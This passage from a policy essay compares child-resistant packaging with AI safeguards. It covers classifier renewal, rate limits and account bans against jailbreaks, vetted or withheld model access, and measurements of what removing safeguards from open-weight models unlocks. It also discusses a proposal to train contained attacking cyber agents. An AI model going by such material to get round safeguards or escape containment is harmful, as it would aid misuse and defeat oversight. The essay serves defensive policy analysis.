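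In a fuller version of the model, Commey tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions and compared four policies. Immediate release with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, and release with almost no safeguards was best in 6.8%, mostly where there was little casual misuse to deter. These shares depend on the ranges tried and are not probabilities. Still, removability alone is a poor reason to drop a safeguard. An owner who keeps a removable safeguard should tell the people who rely on it that it now stops only casual misuse, or they may become careless, as some parents did with safety caps.

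### Renewing it

A harder puzzle or a stronger classifier gains time only if it widens the gap. A stiffer spring or a stricter threshold on the same classifier does not widen it. The time gained is roughly the increase in the gap divided by the amount the gap shrinks each month. Suppose a new classifier cuts attack success from 10% to 5% without refusing more legitimate requests. That widens the gap by 0.75 in log-odds. If attackers gain 0.075 a month, as they did on CAPTCHAs, the improvement lasts ten months. If they gain 0.15 a month, the rate implied by the growth of AI cyber skills, it lasts five. At that faster rate, an owner who needs four months to build and test each classifier would have to start on the next one almost immediately.

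Renewing a safeguard is a poor choice when its intended users no longer do anything better than the party it is meant to exclude, as with the CAPTCHA grid of nine pictures.

#### Checking that usability has not fallen

After every change, the owner should repeat the usability test with the same pass mark and a new panel drawn from the same groups. The test conditions should also match ordinary use. In the adult test, the CPSC has each person work alone and provides only the instructions that come with the package. People testing a redesigned AI safeguard should also see only its normal notices, because a briefing would make the safeguard look easier to use than it is.

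A panel of 100 will usually miss a moderate decline. If usability fell from 95% to 90%, two panels would need about 430 people each for an 80% chance of finding a significant difference.

Developers of AI safeguards can learn more from the same amount of data by sending identical legitimate requests through the old and new versions. Suppose that, out of 10,000 requests, the new version refuses 30 that the old one answered and answers 12 that the old one refused. Refusals rise by a net 18, while chance alone would typically produce a difference of six or seven. People can then read the 42 requests on which the versions disagree to see who is losing access. The developer has to repeat the resistance test at the same time, in case the new version has become more lenient.

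### Limiting what gets through

An owner can also accept that some people will defeat the safeguard, and limit how much they can get when they do. The CPSC requires this for certain liquids, whose containers must be child-resistant and must also release no more than 2 ml each time someone shakes or squeezes the opened, upturned bottle. The Commission once asked for comments on extending this requirement to certain products containing hydrocarbons (Federal Register, 2000). According to a CPSC meeting log, Commission staff told trade associations that the staff had no information to support adding any product categories.

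Some makers of children's liquid medicines have added similar devices voluntarily. A flow restrictor fits in the neck of the bottle and narrows the opening, or seals it until someone inserts a dosing syringe. Lovegrove, Weidle and Budnitz explain in *Ingestion of Over-the-Counter Liquid Medications* that a restrictor, unlike a cap, works even if an adult forgets to close the bottle.

*Efficacy of Flow Restrictors in Limiting Access of Liquid Medicines* (2013) reports a randomised trial in which 110 children aged three and four each tried to empty an uncapped bottle with a restrictor and another bottle without one. Within two minutes, they emptied 96% of the ordinary bottles that were open and 82% of those with a badly closed cap. They emptied only 6% of the bottles with restrictors in ten minutes, and none in the first six. Children aged four and a half or more were better at getting out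 25 ml or more, so the restrictor also relies partly on the child being less capable. But even a more capable child needs several minutes, which gives an adult time to notice.

Evidence from homes is encouraging but less clear. *Flow Restrictors and Reduction of Accidental Ingestions of Over-the-Counter Medications* (Paul, Reynolds and colleagues, 2019) studied poison-centre reports before and after manufacturers began adding restrictors to children's liquid acetaminophen (paracetamol) in 2011. Reports of children under six swallowing it unsupervised fell by 36%, from 507 to 326 per million bottles sold, and reports with clinically significant effects fell by 27%. Afterwards, acetaminophen reports also declined faster than those for ibuprofen, which had no restrictors, but only modestly, so something that affected both drugs may account for part of the 36% drop. Part of it may also come from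 parents being less likely to call about a mouthful than about an empty bottle.

Manufacturers had no standard to follow, so they introduced a variety of designs, according to ProPublica. A result for one flow restrictor may therefore not hold for another. *Restricted Delivery Systems* (2020), a draft guide from the US Food and Drug Administration, proposes that a bottle should take at least five minutes to release a dose that would harm a two-year-old. For acetaminophen, that dose is 2,400 mg, or 75 ml at a common children's strength. For the antihistamine diphenhydramine, it is 90 mg, or 36 ml.

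A limit of 2 ml per squeeze slows a persistent child but doesn't cap the total, since 18 squeezes would still give the child 36 ml. Where the gap between a helpful and a harmful dose is small, the FDA recommends a type that gives access to one dose at a time. Even that may not be enough for liquid opioids, since Lovegrove and colleagues warn that small volumes can kill.

The guide treats restrictors as an addition to child-resistant caps. It warns against designs so awkward that people stop using them properly. It also recommends testing each device for 1.5 times the number of doses in the bottle. As of May 2026, the FDA still listed the guide as a non-binding draft.

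### Rate limits and account bans

A limit on requests to an AI service works roughly like a restrictor on a bottle. The diphenhydramine example suggests basing the limit on how much help would be dangerous over a day or a month. A limit on the length of each answer is like the 2 ml rule, because the user can ask again.

Account bans work differently, because each failed attack brings the attacker closer to losing access. Suppose a service flags every failed attempt and closes an account at the third flag. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, an account yields on average 3p/(1 − p) harmful answers before it closes. For someone who needs 20 such answers, the results are:

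| Attack success rate | Harmful answers per account | Accounts needed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.33 | About 60 |
| 50% | 3 | About 7 |
| 90% | 27 | Usually 1 |

Bans therefore help a lot while a safeguard still stops most attempts, but very little once attackers have a reliable jailbreak. They also work only if opening 60 accounts is difficult, so developers often combine them with identity checks.

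The filter also flags legitimate users. At a false-flag rate of 0.05%, a customer would reach three flags after about 6,000 requests, but a toxicologist whose requests trigger the filter one time in ten would reach three after about 30 requests. Flags should therefore expire, or a person should review them before closing an account.

There is much less evidence for these measures than for flow restrictors. Commey lists rate limits and identity controls among the options open to providers but doesn't estimate how well they work. Providers could find out by recording how often banned users return under new accounts and how many move to another service. Neither rate limits nor identity controls are available for an open-weight model running on the attacker's own computer.

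### Replacing it with something that doesn't depend on skill

If one breach would do severe harm, limiting the number of breaches isn't enough. The owner then needs a hard barrier, and every available one has drawbacks.

#### Verified identity

Vetted access can remain effective as attackers become more skilled, but it reduces users' privacy, because the provider learns who they are and may see confidential work. It also shuts out some legitimate users, and a company in the middle of a break-in can't wait for approval. Commey suggests an emergency mode in which the provider would authorise known incident responders for one case, in an isolated workspace, with tamper-evident logs and a review afterwards.

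Developers also have a commercial reason to restrict access to their models. Commey points out that restricting access protects subscription revenue whether or not it makes anyone safer. A developer's preference for it is therefore weak evidence that the public benefits. A company can also have a commercial reason to release a model openly, such as winning market share, even though other people are harmed by misuse.

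#### Withheld access

Withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get something comparable. A well-funded attacker may steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign model, while a small hospital's security team may have to wait. In Commey's baseline, sophisticated attackers need about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and defenders need 1.43. In that case, restricting the model gives the attackers a head start, but it may still be worthwhile if it prevents enough casual misuse.

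A compromise is to give selected defenders the model first and release it later. This helps only if they put protection in place before the attackers find a substitute and before the release. The probability of that is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where 1/μ is the average number of years defenders need, 1/λ is the average for attackers, and τ is the length of the head start in years. In one of Commey's cases, defenders take two years on average, attackers take three months, and the head start lasts a year. The probability is then 0.5/4.5 × (1 − e^(−4.5)), or 11%. Extending the head start indefinitely would raise it only to 11.1%.

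Faster deployment helps much more. In the baseline, where defenders take about five months, the probability can reach 72%. It could not exceed 45% if attackers found a substitute in four months on average, which is at the low end of recent lags for open-weight models. Anyone planning a head start should therefore record how quickly its recipients deploy fixes, as well as how long they have had the model.

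Under the baseline assumptions, early access for defenders followed by release scores −1.067, immediate release with safeguards −1.112 and permanent control −1.459. Permanent control scored best in 18.3% of the 2,048 combinations, but that share varied from 7.7% to 32.3% when Commey narrowed or widened the ranges. It did best when casual misuse was severe and attackers were slow to find substitutes. The model is more useful for deciding what to measure than for choosing a policy.

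#### Dangerous knowledge left out of training

Removing dangerous documents before training leaves less for a jailbreak to extract. Training a finished model to "unlearn" the material is weaker, because further training can restore it. Either way, legitimate researchers can't get that knowledge from the model either.

Zhuo and colleagues doubt that filtering does much against cyberattacks. A model can work out an attack using general reasoning and coding skills, and an agent can look up what it doesn't know. Filtering is probably more useful for facts that take experiments to discover, as in parts of biology, though a user who has a paper that was filtered out could still give it to the model.

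### What safeguards hide in open-weight models

The owner of an open-weight model has to make these choices before release. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way of estimating a model's usable dangerous ability with its safeguards intact and again after removing them, and calls the difference the safety gap. This gap is between two versions of one model, so it is not a capability gap between two parties.

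The estimate multiplies the share of dangerous requests a model answers by its accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions about related knowledge. In Meta's Llama 3 family, most models with intact safeguards answered fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests, while models with their safeguards removed answered up to 95%. Accuracy rose from about 55% for the 1-billion-parameter model to about 85% for the 405-billion-parameter model, and removing safeguards barely changed it.

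The safety gap therefore grew with model size, as it also did in the Qwen 2.5 family. The intact models' combined score stayed roughly constant and mostly below 0.05, so a developer who tested only the intact models would have seen little sign of the growing danger. The safeguards had made the models less likely to use their knowledge but had not removed any of it.

The raw scores may understate how fast the danger grows, because random guessing would get 25% of four-option questions right. After correcting for guessing, the smallest model scored about 40% and the largest about 80%. The corrected score roughly doubled, while raw accuracy rose by about half.

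The finding has important limits. Dombrowski and colleagues studied only two model families, both now old, and neither had safeguards designed to survive tampering. A model that does well on harmless questions may still answer dangerous ones poorly, in which case the estimate is too high. Removing safeguards also sometimes lowered the models' accuracy on trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, although one method avoided this.

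The results still support testing an open-weight model without its safeguards before release, since that is the version a capable attacker will use. A model's size also offers some protection, because large models need a lot of hardware. The developer of Kimi K3 recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run it. However, anyone with enough hardware could offer the model to others.

### Training AI agents to attack

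Zhuo and colleagues argue that safeguards that rely on the user being less capable are failing in cybersecurity. Data filters, refusals, output filters and access controls all rest on assumptions about what attackers can do, and those assumptions become less reliable as agents improve and spread. Tools that look for vulnerabilities are also poor at predicting how someone would exploit them. Defenders therefore need agents that can attack, to find the exploitable flaws before attackers do.

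Under their proposal, developers would train the agents on simulated networks, where each attack either works or fails, which gives a clear training signal. They would grade each version by how well it attacks and keep the strongest in isolated, audited environments. They would then use the attack records of those versions to train separate agents that detect and repair flaws, and release only these defensive agents.

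Zhuo and colleagues answer the objection that attackers might avoid unreliable agents by pointing out that crude tools such as phishing kits spread because they were cheap. They answer the objection that AI progress might stall by arguing that existing models are dangerous enough to justify preparing. Both objections have since weakened, as criminals and a state-sponsored group have used coding agents in real attacks, and AI cyber skills grew faster in 2026 than earlier trends implied. Zhuo and colleagues do concede that good attack data is scarce, that agents handle specialised security tools badly, and that it is hard to ensure that only responsible people use the result.

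Containment is the most serious problem with the plan Zhuo and colleagues propose. They say that access controls fail once models become widely available, yet their plan depends on keeping a highly capable attacking agent contained. The Hugging Face break-in shows the risk, since OpenAI linked it to internal cyber evaluations with reduced safeguards and, as Commey reports, identified an unreleased research model as the main driver. Training attacking agents would require much stronger isolation than those evaluations had.

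Finding a flaw also protects nobody until someone has checked a fix and installed it. Commey notes that generating possible attacks often takes fewer resources than validating every patch. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that passes AI-assisted vulnerability findings to defenders, but gave no figures on how quickly defenders fix the flaws. The case for using attacking agents is therefore strongest where defenders can repair software quickly. It is much weaker in biology, where discovering a new way to cause harm may not lead to any remedy.

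### A decision table

More than one row can apply to the same safeguard.

| Situation | Choice | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| It still deters many casual users at little cost to others | Keep it | Share of misuse deterred, and legitimate work lost |
| The gap is near its minimum, but a new design would widen it | Renew it | Usability among the least able users, and months gained |
| Some attacks succeed, and harm grows with the amount obtained | Limit the harm | Total obtained over time, and use of new accounts |
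| One success could be catastrophic, or the gap has closed | Replace it | Privacy, people excluded, and delay to defenders |
| The model's weights are about to become public | Test it without safeguards, and withhold it if the result is unacceptable | Comparable models already available, and defenders' speed |
| The weights are already public | Prepare defenders | Time from finding a flaw to installing the fix |
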